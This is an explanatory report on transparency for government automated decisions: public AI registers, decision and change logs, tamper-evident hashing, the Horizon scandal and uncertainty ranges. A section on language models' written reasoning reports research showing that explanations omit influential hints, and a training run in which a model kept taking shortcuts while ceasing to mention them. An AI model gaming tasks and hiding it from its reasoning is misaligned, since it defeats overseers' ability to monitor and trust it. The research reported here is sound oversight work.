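| What the agency's freedom-of-information pages disclosed | Agencies |
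|---|---|
| It uses automated decision-making | 4 |
| A mention of automated decision-making, without confirming its use | 9 |
| No mention | 10 |

No agency had published a policy or guidelines on automated decisions. The OAIC did not ask agencies with authority to automate decisions whether they used it, so the review does not show that 19 agencies were hiding automation. From news reports and other outside evidence, the OAIC identified two that were probably automating decisions without disclosing it. It found no evidence either way for the other 17. The report does not name the agencies, so a person who wants to know about a particular agency still has to ask it.

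In the United States, an agency can exempt a system from the strictest rules by reclassifying it. The White House budget office, in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards around "high-impact" AI or stop using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, testing before use, monitoring and human oversight.

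Under the memorandum, some uses are presumed to be high-impact, such as deciding who gets certain government benefits, but an agency can determine that a particular system does not meet the definition. It might argue, for example, that officials use a fraud score only to choose which files to open first, so the score is not a principal basis for any decision. The duties and their deadline then no longer apply. The system can stay in the agency's public inventory, but there will be no assessment for a claimant to request. The number of high-impact systems could therefore fall because agencies withdrew dangerous systems or because they relabelled them. A reader would need the agency's reasons for each change to tell which.

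### New York's test of compulsory publication

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. Employers that do not comply can be fined.

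For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites for these documents, as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might therefore be breaking the law, using a tool the law doesn't cover, or using no such tool. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is true, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

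The New York State Comptroller, in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city had done little to distinguish them either. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received two about hiring tools in two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

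Complaints are a poor way to enforce a duty to publish, because the people who would complain don't know what has been left unpublished. Requiring every agency to answer, even those with nothing to disclose, would be an easy improvement. In 14 of the 110 Australian statements that Weatherall and colleagues collected, the agency declares that it does not use AI. If such a statement later proves false, readers can hold the agency to account for it.

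### Entries that omit what a challenger needs

A tool's entry in a public register can omit useful information. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model since 2021 to flag possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable loans for people waiting for their first benefit payment. An employee reviews each flagged request and decides whether to pay. DWP eventually published a record for the tool, but Trendall found that the department had withheld information in 17 fields. The withheld information covers the quantity of data, how DWP collects and processes the data, who has access to them and with whom DWP shares them.

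DWP says it withheld the details because they could help people to defraud it. The register's policy allows this. Departments should leave out anything they could lawfully refuse to release if someone requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act. They should give a broader description where possible and avoid withholding too much for commercial reasons.

A person who is refused information under the Act can complain and have the decision on that complaint enforced. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the register has no such route, so departments risk "marking their own homework". A document from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, also records that DWP cited the register's exemptions policy, whose exemptions come from the Act, in a dispute over an actual information request.

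Canada's forms have few redactions, but many of the answers are "yes" or "no". Employment and Social Development Canada reported that it had documented ways of testing its data for bias, resolving problems with data quality and guarding against outdated data, but that none of these documents were public. It also stated that claimants had a way to challenge a decision and that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions.

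The accuracy figure in the same form is of little help to a claimant. The department states that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. In the earlier assessment, it also stated that only about 10% of recalculations lead to a change. If that still holds, a program that labelled every claim "no change" would also be right 90% of the time. Whether the model does better depends on what the 90% measures, which the form doesn't define. A claimant would want to know how many people the model wrongly passed over and how much they lost. The earlier form included an estimate of the loss for someone entitled to more (a median of 300 dollars and an average of 900 dollars), but the later form leaves it out.

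IRCC has assessed the impact of its visa triage system, which sorts applications for visitor visas from abroad by complexity. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but it cannot refuse anyone, and officers make every final decision. IRCC rated the system Level II and described its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

Das and colleagues compared that assessment with what applicants wrote online. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer. The assessment describes bias tests, audit trails and change logs but repeatedly states that this material isn't public. It gives little detail on which features of an application the model uses, how it defines complexity or how the sorting affects the outcome.

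The peer review is more informative. The National Research Council, a federal research body, described the model as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. It suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. The review dates from 2018, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the directive on automated decisions, which came into force in 2019.

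Meanwhile, applicants were trying to work out the criteria themselves. The researchers collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and focused on the roughly 5% about visitor visas. People shared their bank balances, compared waiting times and asked whether an American visa would speed things up. One person wrote that a friend was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover. Others were waiting for parents to arrive before a baby was born.

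These posts are not a representative sample, and they cannot show that the algorithm caused any refusal, since officers refuse applications. But they show that applicants could not learn from the published safeguards what a successful application needs, which was their main question. They also suggest that the "little to no impact" rating overlooks the harm of longer waits for applicants whose files the system does not select for faster processing.

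The entries in Canada's AI register are shorter still, with fields for a system's purpose, users, data sources, developer and results. Das and colleagues found that 24% of entries did not specify the system's data, and that many did not indicate that the system could be wrong. A border agency tool that matches travellers' names against watch lists and other records draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry gives almost no indication of how officers treat a match. Someone stopped at the border would need to know whether the match obliged the officer to act or only prompted a closer look.

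The Australian statements vary most because agencies write them in their own words. Weatherall and colleagues found 19 that repeated or paraphrased the official standard and added nothing of substance. Fourteen did not mention human oversight, and half of those came from agencies that use AI. In five cases, the researchers could not tell whether the agency was using AI. Readers have little recourse against a poor statement, since the policy sets no consequences for one and Australian courts are reluctant to enforce a mere policy.

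Australia's Freedom of Information Act may give an affected person an argument that a general transparency policy does not. Under section 10, an agency must not disadvantage a person by applying an unpublished rule or practice if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had they known about it. The OAIC considers the use of automated decision-making to be operational information that agencies must publish. From 10 December 2026, agencies must also describe automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to a submission from the Attorney-General's Department.

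### Whether anyone reads them

There is little evidence about who reads public registers. The UK government said from the start that its register would build public trust. The Government Digital Service lists an evaluation of the register's effect on trust and understanding as complete in March 2026. According to the evaluation's summary, staff analysed published records and gained insights for future policy, but the summary includes no findings. A review of the records could show whether they are clear, but the researchers would also have to ask readers whether the records changed their trust.

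Public registers probably have few ordinary readers. A person must suspect that an algorithm played a part, then know that a register exists and find the right entry under a name that only the department uses. In the Reddit posts about visitor visas, applicants discussed refusals and delays, which they could see, but hardly ever algorithms. Weatherall and colleagues found that very few Australian agencies linked to their statement from their website's main menu, although the standard recommends this.

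Publication also takes time. Australia's Department of Education, responding to the OAIC's plans for fuller disclosure, asked that any extra burden on agencies be appropriate and well targeted. This objection is somewhat persuasive for internal chatbots, but less so for systems that affect people's income or right to travel, because a department should already have the information about those.

### How journalists, auditors and legislators use the records

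The best argument for registers is that they are useful to a small number of specialised readers. The published forms let anyone compare two assessments of similar Canadian systems and see that the answer about public scrutiny had changed. Das and colleagues could count 46 listed systems from Microsoft because hundreds of entries shared the same fields. The Dutch auditors could check the government's own answers against a public list.

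The DWP record is a good test because many people had already been pressing for information. After DWP published it, Trendall could report which kinds of detail were missing and which legal exemption the department had relied on. But most of the important facts came from elsewhere. DWP's top official wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that the model had directly saved less than 5 million pounds in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. In July 2025, after requests from campaigners, DWP published a separate fairness analysis. It showed that the model referred foreign nationals for checks more often than British ones, though officials rejected the two groups' referred requests at similar rates. The model also made more referrals for people aged 35 and over, even though fewer of those referrals proved correct. DWP has promised to retrain the model.

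The National Audit Office had exposed the fraud problem in 2020, and charities and MPs asked about the remedy. The department released the register entry late and with gaps, and the entry mostly repeated what was already public. A fuller entry, published when the tool went live, would have let the same people ask about nationality and age years earlier.

A duty to publish also gives legislators grounds to question a department that has neglected it. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023) contains the reply to a parliamentary inquiry about the department's assessments, whether anyone had found it in breach of the directive, and what consequences had followed. IRCC listed seven published assessments.

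Departments may also benefit. To fill the British register, each one had to search for the tools it uses that affect the public, and it cannot supervise tools it doesn't know about. Claimants benefit indirectly if officials find and fix a bad tool before anyone has to complain.

Records in the British register describe tools and exclude personal data, so they don't explain individual decisions. If DWP refuses someone an advance, that person can learn from the register that a fraud model exists and that an employee reviews its referrals, but not whether the model flagged them, which version was running that day or what the employee looked at before refusing.

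## Logs of decisions and of changes to the model

A decision log should record the details of individual decisions, which a public register leaves out, and a change log should record changes to the model. Both logs are better evidence if software or staff make each entry when the decision or change happens.

### What a decision log must hold

A decision log is complete enough if a stranger could use it to reconstruct the case. In the invented example, that would mean reconstructing how the ministry adopted its new heating subsidy with an income limit of 24,000 euros and then turned a household away.

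| What the log records | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November, 10:42 |
| Inputs as the system saw them | Three people; yearly income of 24,600 euros, from the tax office's file of 1 November |
| Versions | Eligibility program 2.3; subsidy rule of 1 October |
| Output | Not eligible, income above the limit |
| What the official saw | The result and the income figure, but not the date of the tax file; buttons for "confirm" and "refer to a colleague" |
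| What the official did | Pressed "confirm" after 20 seconds and gave no reason |

On 20 November the tax office corrects the household's income to 23,800 euros. If the log held only a link to the tax file, anyone who reopened the case in December would see that the household was eligible and be unable to explain the refusal. The log therefore needs a copy of the figure that the program used. It also needs the versions of both the rule and the program, because the program may have run without error while applying last year's limit.

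Many systems would not record the information in the last two rows. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs concentrate on system events, such as inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors. Many serious failures arise from how people and software share the work: who was responsible for what, whether anyone really oversaw it, and how they corrected mistakes.

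If officials confirm thousands of refusals in a few seconds each, the ministry will struggle to argue that a human reviewed them. But an experienced official may need only the 20 seconds in the example for a simple case, and one who knows that the software times every screen may just leave the page open for longer.

### What a change log must hold

A log entry such as "Program 2.3" is useful only if someone can find out how that version differs from 2.2. A policy recommendation has no individual cases, so the change log is the main record of how the advice came about. Here is one entry for the subsidy model.

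| What the log records | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Date and version | 14 May; version 1.0 becomes 1.1 |
| Change | Take-up at 600 euros revised from 70% to 74%; take-up at 500 euros stays at 70% |
| Reason | In a trial in two towns, more households claimed the larger payment |
| Responsible | Proposed by a modeller, approved by the head of the modelling unit |
| Effect on the result | Cost rises from 33.6 to 35.52 million euros, so the saving of 1.4 million becomes an extra cost of 0.52 million |
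| Effect on the advice | The advice lapses, because take-up has passed 72.9% |

The new cost is 35.52 million euros, which is 600 euros for each of 59,200 households (74% of 80,000). A log entry that read only "parameters updated" would have been accurate, but it would not have shown which parameters changed or by how much.

Modellers can record the effect of a change only if they run the model before and after it, and they should make one change at a time. If they had also cut the number of eligible households to about 75,700 in the same release, the cost would have returned to 33.6 million, and readers would have seen no effect even though each change altered the cost.

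The two logs are more useful together. If the ministry discovers that version 2.3 of the model misread some incomes, the change log shows when that version was in use and the decision log lists every household it affected. The ministry can then correct each case, even if the household never complained.

A change log still leaves out whatever the modellers tried and abandoned. If someone ran the model at 68%, 70% and 74% before the first release, then published the figure that gave a saving, the log would contain no record of the other runs. Recording every run would reveal this, but would make the important entries hard to find among thousands of routine ones and might discourage modellers from experimenting.

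### How to make later alterations detectable

An agency facing criticism has a motive to tidy up its records. Cryptography cannot stop it, but can let other people detect the change.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single digit gives a quite different one. Nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same string. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash.

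| Entry | What the ministry hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text of entry 1 | Hash A |
| 2 | The text of entry 2, plus hash A | Hash B |
| 3 | The text of entry 3, plus hash B | Hash C |

If an official later changes the income in entry 1 from 24,600 to 25,600 euros, hash A changes, and so do B and C. But the ministry owns the log, so it could recalculate the whole chain and present the new version as the original. To prevent this, the ministry has to deposit the latest hash somewhere outside its control, for example with the national audit office every evening. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the deposited one.

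Checking a single entry against a chain requires all the entries that follow it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The ministry hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. It publishes this last hash, called the root. In a log of eight entries, the household with entry 3 needs only three other hashes to recalculate the root: the one for entry 4, the one for entries 1 and 2 together, and the one for entries 5 to 8. Each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of 100,000 entries requires 17. The household can confirm that the log includes its case without seeing anyone else's income.

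The ministry can use the same tool to commit to a rule before officials apply it. Coin Center's *How can Cryptographic Proofs Provide a Guarantee of Financial Solvency?* compares a cryptographic commitment to a sealed envelope. The ministry hashes its eligibility program together with a long random number and publishes the result before the first decision. If a dispute reaches court, the ministry gives the judge the program and the number, and the judge's expert repeats the calculation. A match shows that the ministry wrote the program before it made any decisions. Without the random number, an outsider could guess the income limit by hashing the program with each plausible value until a result matched the published one.

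In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) considered how to ensure accountability for decisions made by computers, such as whom to audit for tax or grant a visa. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* outlines a protocol for such systems that combines cryptographic commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The protocol produces an audit log whose integrity the public can check.

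The Department for Work and Pensions, which withholds details of its fraud model, could publish a cryptographic commitment to the model and then prove that it applied that same model to every request, while keeping the model secret. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies a similar design to secret surveillance orders from courts. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions, prove that those actions are consistent, and calculate overall statistics without exposing any single investigation. The cryptography ran efficiently in tests, so computing power is probably not the main obstacle.

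These methods prove that a log or a rule has not changed since someone published its hash, but not that the entries were true. The chain would preserve the tax office's mistaken 24,600 euros as securely as the correct figure. The methods also do not show that the log is complete, since a decision that nobody entered leaves no gap in the chain. The ministry could reduce this second problem by sending each household a copy of its entry and the hashes needed to check it. Anyone with a decision letter but no valid entry would then have evidence of an omission. Proof that officials followed a secret rule also does not help someone who is complaining that the rule is unfair.

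### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

False entries in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, ruined many subpostmasters, the people who ran local post offices in the UK. Horizon reported shortfalls in branch accounts. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the faulty system. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create shortfalls and that staff at its supplier, Fujitsu, could alter branch accounts remotely. Tamper-evident logs might have exposed some secret alterations, but they would not have helped with shortfalls created by bugs.

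The law made these entries hard to dispute. Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a statement from a computer in a criminal trial had to prove that the computer was working properly. The Post Office was among those who wanted this requirement removed. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament followed its advice. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not, as *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) explains.

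That evidence is usually in the logs and bug reports of whoever runs the system. The defendant needs those records to rebut the presumption, but because of the presumption the prosecution does not have to produce them. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* recounts that Horizon's operators knew of bugs but defendants did not hear of them. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could argue their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

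In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blamed the wrongful Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. This is a fair point, because better logs would have achieved little if the Post Office had withheld them. But the ministry also accepted that changing the presumption could help defendants examine computer evidence and put more of the burden on whoever supplies it.

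Peers proposed such a change in the same debate. Their amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, citing a letter from the minister, said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests. He added that criminal justice there had not stopped functioning. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to deal with the matter through court rules.

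The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked correctly. That concern is reasonable for text messages and phone records, which most defendants do not dispute. It applies less to the peers' amendment, which would have required proof only after a reasonable challenge. The committee approved draft changes to the hearsay rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The committee's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, do not change the hearsay rules.

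### Lines of reasoning that never enter the record

Subpostmasters disputed figures that were in the record, but for people who claim disability benefits in the United States, software may determine which arguments get into the record at all. Examiners at the first stage of a claim must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how the tool takes them screen by screen through a five-step test set out in regulations. It then generates a standard explanation of the decision, which judges read if the claimant appeals.

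If the law allows an examiner to reach a decision by two routes but the screens offer only one, the resulting document will contain only that route. A judge reading it cannot tell whether the examiner considered and rejected the other route or never had the option.

Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, gives an example from version 9.0 of the tool. Without amending the regulation, the agency set up the software to block examiners from deciding claims under one particular rule, which relates a person's capacity for work to a finding on disability. But the agency's stated purpose was to stop people from using the rule inadvertently, so the block may only have prevented a legal mistake. Talbert does not identify a claimant who lost because of it.

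A second example is the risk assessment tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to recommend whether to detain people. As in the first example, the agency changed the software, so that the tool could no longer recommend release. Talbert reports that one study estimated that this cut releases by half.

Talbert thinks that a change of this kind may legally be a rule, which the agency should publish for comment before adopting it. The argument covers tools that officials are required to use in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests, that limit lawful reasoning across many cases, and whose output becomes the record that courts review. An agency could answer that eCAT merely organises individual decisions, and that US law exempts rules of internal procedure from public comment. The strength of that answer would depend largely on whether examiners can work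 around eCAT's screens, and outsiders cannot judge this without seeing the screens.

For that reason, the subsidy log above lists the buttons on the official's screen as well as the one the official pressed. A change log should cover forms and menus too. If the ministry removed the "refer" button in version 2.4, the eligibility program's accuracy statistics might not change, but officials would lose their only alternative to confirming a refusal.

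### Chatbot conversations as evidence

Officials who consult a chatbot create a log, even unintentionally. In 2025 DOGE, the cost-cutting unit that also promoted SweetREX, ended grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal funding agency. Three scholarly associations sued and obtained documents that show how DOGE chose which grants to end.

Particle.news' *Court Filings Show DOGE Used ChatGPT to Purge NEH Grants* reports that DOGE used a fixed prompt to ask ChatGPT whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), with a yes-or-no answer required within 120 characters. The prompt did not include a working definition of DEI. ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 proposals, or 91%. One cancelled grant was $349,000 for a North Carolina museum to replace its heating and air conditioning.

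On 7 May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants and had violated the Constitution in selecting them. The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that she called the case a textbook example of viewpoint discrimination.

The prompt is good evidence of what officials did, because it preserves the exact question they asked and shows that they left its central term undefined. ChatGPT's answers are weaker evidence of why each grant ended. Only 42 grants survived, and if those were among the 1,163 proposals, at least 64 others were cancelled although ChatGPT had not flagged them. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, says that some grants ended even though NEH staff had concluded that they did not conflict with the new administration's policies. So people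 made decisions that are not in the chat records. The plaintiffs also say that DOGE and NEH staff discussed the process on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in breach of federal records law.

Freedom-of-information requests can produce similar material without a lawsuit. They revealed the instructions for SweetREX, and in 2025 *New Scientist* used one to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, including a question about which podcasts he should appear on. Such requests work only if the department has the conversation in its files. If an official uses a personal account, the department may have no copy, and the official can delete the chat.

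### Whether a model's written reasoning explains its output

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Experiments suggest that this text often omits what influenced the answer, so an agency that files it as the reasons for a decision may have an incomplete record.

Researchers commonly test whether a model explains its reasoning accurately by asking it a question, then asking again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and an accurate explanation would mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which explanations from models trained to reason mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, which was still better than for models without this training. If a foreign surname swayed a model that screened subsidy claims, its written reasons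 might therefore mention only income and household size.

Other experiments test whether the answer depends on the written steps. Researchers delete steps, or insert an error and check whether it carries through to the rest of the text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses the second method and concludes that the steps' influence varies with the task's difficulty. A finding about one kind of case may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model.

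Training can make the problem worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (scoring well without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
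| Features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Shortcuts taken without any mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% of all shortcuts |

The model still took shortcuts but had learned to stop mentioning them. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

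This was a single small run, and its percentages may not apply to other models. But a government that buys a language model usually cannot tell from the log whether the supplier's training discouraged certain statements, so it should ask the supplier. Models also differ in how far they can control what they write. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew at its launch because the test for it did not yet exist.

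An agency should still keep the text, because an official may have read and relied on it. The log should label it as part of the model's output. A challenger who wants evidence of what influenced the answer would do better to change one input, such as the surname, and rerun the case many times, since a language model may answer the same question differently each time.

### How long to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits.

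| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever develops the system (the provider) | Build it so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |
| 26(6) | Whoever uses the system (the deployer) | Keep the logs under its control for an appropriate period of at least six months |

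The EU has postponed these duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A simulation that only advises a ministry on a general rule is probably not high-risk, so the subsidy model's change log would still be voluntary.

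The Act is not very specific about what logs must contain. The European Commission's *Article 12* calls for a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. It specifies particular entries, including the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. A log could serve the article's stated purposes of identifying risks and monitoring how a system works without recording what an official saw in one claimant's case.

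Disputes can also last much longer than six months. Some subpostmasters waited two decades for courts to clear them. Before Horizon, the Post Office used a system called Capture. Lord Beamish told the Lords in the March debate that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised the issue, so campaigners had to piece together how it worked. At the time of the debate, the first conviction based on Capture was only just going to the Court of Appeal, and the person convicted had died.

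Privacy is a better reason than storage cost for deleting logs early. At 100 kilobytes each, 100,000 case records would take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. But a log of benefit decisions collects people's incomes, illnesses and family circumstances in one place, where thieves could steal the data and other departments might want to use it. Data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, and this requirement takes precedence over Article 19.

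A ministry could keep different parts of the record for different periods. Programs, rules and change logs contain little personal data, so it could keep them indefinitely. It could delete a household's inputs once the last deadline for an appeal had passed, unless a dispute was still open. If the hash chain contains only a hash of each case file combined with a random number, the ministry can destroy both the file and the number without breaking the chain. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system that combines this kind of accountable deletion with protection against back-dating.

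Nobody can reconstruct a decision from the hash of a deleted file, so a household that discovers an error years later would need its own copy of the file. Even within the retention period, an agency may be unable to find its logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* says that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. If the agency enclosed the household's log entry with the decision letter, the household would not have to rely on the agency's records.

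## Uncertainty ranges on policy estimates

The logs could record the ministry's estimate of 33.6 million euros without showing how far the real cost might differ from it. The economist Charles Manski calls the habit of publishing such exact figures "incredible certitude", because they often rest on limited data and unsupported assumptions. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), exact predictions of policy outcomes are routine and expressions of uncertainty are rare.

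Two of the practices that Manski lists behind the habit fit the heating subsidy. "Wishful extrapolation" means using an untenable assumption to extend a finding to new circumstances. The ministry comes close to this when it assumes that the 70% take-up of a 500-euro payment will hold for a 600-euro one. In "dueling certitudes", opponents make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. If the ministry announces a saving of 1.4 million and the tenants' association announces an extra cost of 1 million, the public hears two figures stated with certainty, though the two sides may disagree only about whether take-up will be 70% or 75%.

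*Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) finds incredible certitude in American arguments about climate change too. One example is the American Meteorological Society's statement that those who study the evidence "overwhelmingly agree". The paper classes this as "conventional certitude", meaning a prediction that people generally accept but that is not necessarily true. The label doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, so a critic still needs evidence.

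### Four sources of uncertainty

An estimate can be wrong for different reasons, and more data helps with only some of them.

| Source | In the heating subsidy | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | A survey of some households gives a slightly different take-up from a count of all of them | A larger survey |
| Uncertain parameters | Nobody has measured take-up at 600 euros across the country | A trial, or evidence from similar increases |
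| Uncertain model structure | The model assumes that every group of households claims at the same rate | A comparison with models built differently |
| Unknown future conditions | A harsh winter or a jump in energy prices could bring in more claims | Nothing before the winter, though modellers can estimate the cost under each condition |

The interval next to a published statistic usually covers only sampling error. Suppose the ministry's 70% had come from a random survey of 1,600 eligible households. The usual formula for a 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,600), which is about 2.2 percentage points. Take-up would then lie between 67.8% and 72.2%, and the cost between 32.5 and 34.7 million euros. That whole interval is below the present cost of 35.0 million, which suggests a saving, but the survey covered people who were entitled to 500 euros. A survey ten times as large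 would narrow the interval without providing any information about take-up at 600 euros.

Predictions about new policies often come with no uncertainty range. Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues (2021), in *Structural models for policy-making*, point out that economists commonly estimate a model's parameters and then predict a policy's effects as if those estimates were the true values. When Eisenhauer and colleagues accounted for parameter uncertainty in an influential model of how people invest in education and skills, they found considerable uncertainty in its policy predictions.

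### How repeated runs produce a range

To produce a range, modellers first choose plausible values for each uncertain input. A program then runs the model thousands of times, picking a new set of these values each time. The modellers remove the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the results, which leaves a 90% range.

The subsidy model is so simple that a few runs are enough. Suppose the modellers think take-up at 600 euros could be between 65% and 80%.

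| Take-up at 600 euros | Cost (million euros) | Compared with the present 35.0 million |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 31.2 | Saving of 3.8 million |
| 70% | 33.6 | Saving of 1.4 million |
| 72.9% | 35.0 | No difference |
| 80% | 38.4 | Extra cost of 3.4 million |

According to the ministry's card, the advice no longer holds if take-up exceeds 72.9%. This reversal point is more useful to a challenger, such as the tenants' association, than the ends of the range, because the association only has to show that take-up will probably exceed it.

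The probability that the new rule costs more also depends on how likely the modellers assume each value in the range to be. If every value between 65% and 80% is equally likely, the chance is 47%. If 70% is the most likely value and the probability falls steadily to zero at both ends, the chance drops to 33%, even though the range and the evidence are the same. The modellers should therefore publish the shape of the distribution and their reason for choosing it.

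They also have to decide which inputs vary together. The table keeps the cost of the present rule at 35.0 million. But suppose take-up is uncertain mainly because of the weather, and a harsh winter would raise it equally under either rule. The present rule would then cost 50 million times take-up, and the new one 48 million times take-up. The new rule would always be cheaper, by 1.3 to 1.6 million, and the advice would never reverse. So with the same 15-point range for take-up, the saving can be either very doubtful or nearly certain, depending on why take-up varies.

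People who accept the same range may still disagree about what to do. Eisenhauer and colleagues compare the recommendations from different formal rules for making decisions under uncertainty. If the present subsidy rule's cost stays at 35.0 million, three of these decision rules lead to the following recommendations on the subsidy.

| Decision rule | Calculation | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost, with all take-up values equally likely | The new rule averages 34.8 million | Adopt the new rule |
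| Lowest cost in the worst case | The new rule could cost 38.4 million | Keep the present rule |
| Smallest possible regret | Adopting could waste 3.4 million; keeping the present rule could waste 3.8 million | Adopt the new rule |

A ministry with a fixed budget might reasonably care most about the worst case. That is a choice about how much risk to accept, so it belongs on the model card next to the objective.

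### CovidSim: reproducible and still uncertain

In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London used a simulation to estimate how COVID-19 would spread in Britain under different restrictions. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) explains that the team had adapted a model built for pandemic influenza planning, and argues that someone needed to justify using the model and its original parameters for a new disease. Neil Ferguson, who led the team, had described the code as "all in my head, completely undocumented". The paper calls the lack of documentation defensible because the team had little time and planned to release the program.

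After the team released the code, known as CovidSim, other researchers reproduced its published results. This answered the suspicion that the program could not produce the same numbers twice. A 2021 study by Wouter Edeling and colleagues found that uncertainty about the inputs had a large effect on the predictions. The two findings are compatible, because reproducing a result means running the code with the same inputs.

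Testing other plausible inputs in a large model takes a great deal of computing. *VECMAtk* (2020) describes software for this purpose and demonstrates it on a different COVID-19 model, the Flu And Coronavirus Simulator. The researchers gave each of six inputs a default value and a plausible range. The "mortality period", for example, had a default of 8 and a range from 4 to 16. The software generated 15,121 combinations of the six inputs, ran the model with each combination on a supercomputer and collected the number of deaths over time.

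It then calculated a Sobol index for each input, which is the fraction of the variance in the results that comes from that input alone. If one input has an index of 0.6, learning its true value would remove about 60% of the variance on average. A challenger with little money could use the indices to decide which assumption to investigate first.

All of these runs vary numbers inside one model. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) also changes the assumptions that make up the model, in a simulated COVID-19 outbreak.

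| Original assumption | Replacement | Change in peak infections | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally likely to meet | People meet through networks | +14.9% | +8,855 |
| Immunity is permanent | Immunity fades after 180 days | +22.3% | +15,240 |
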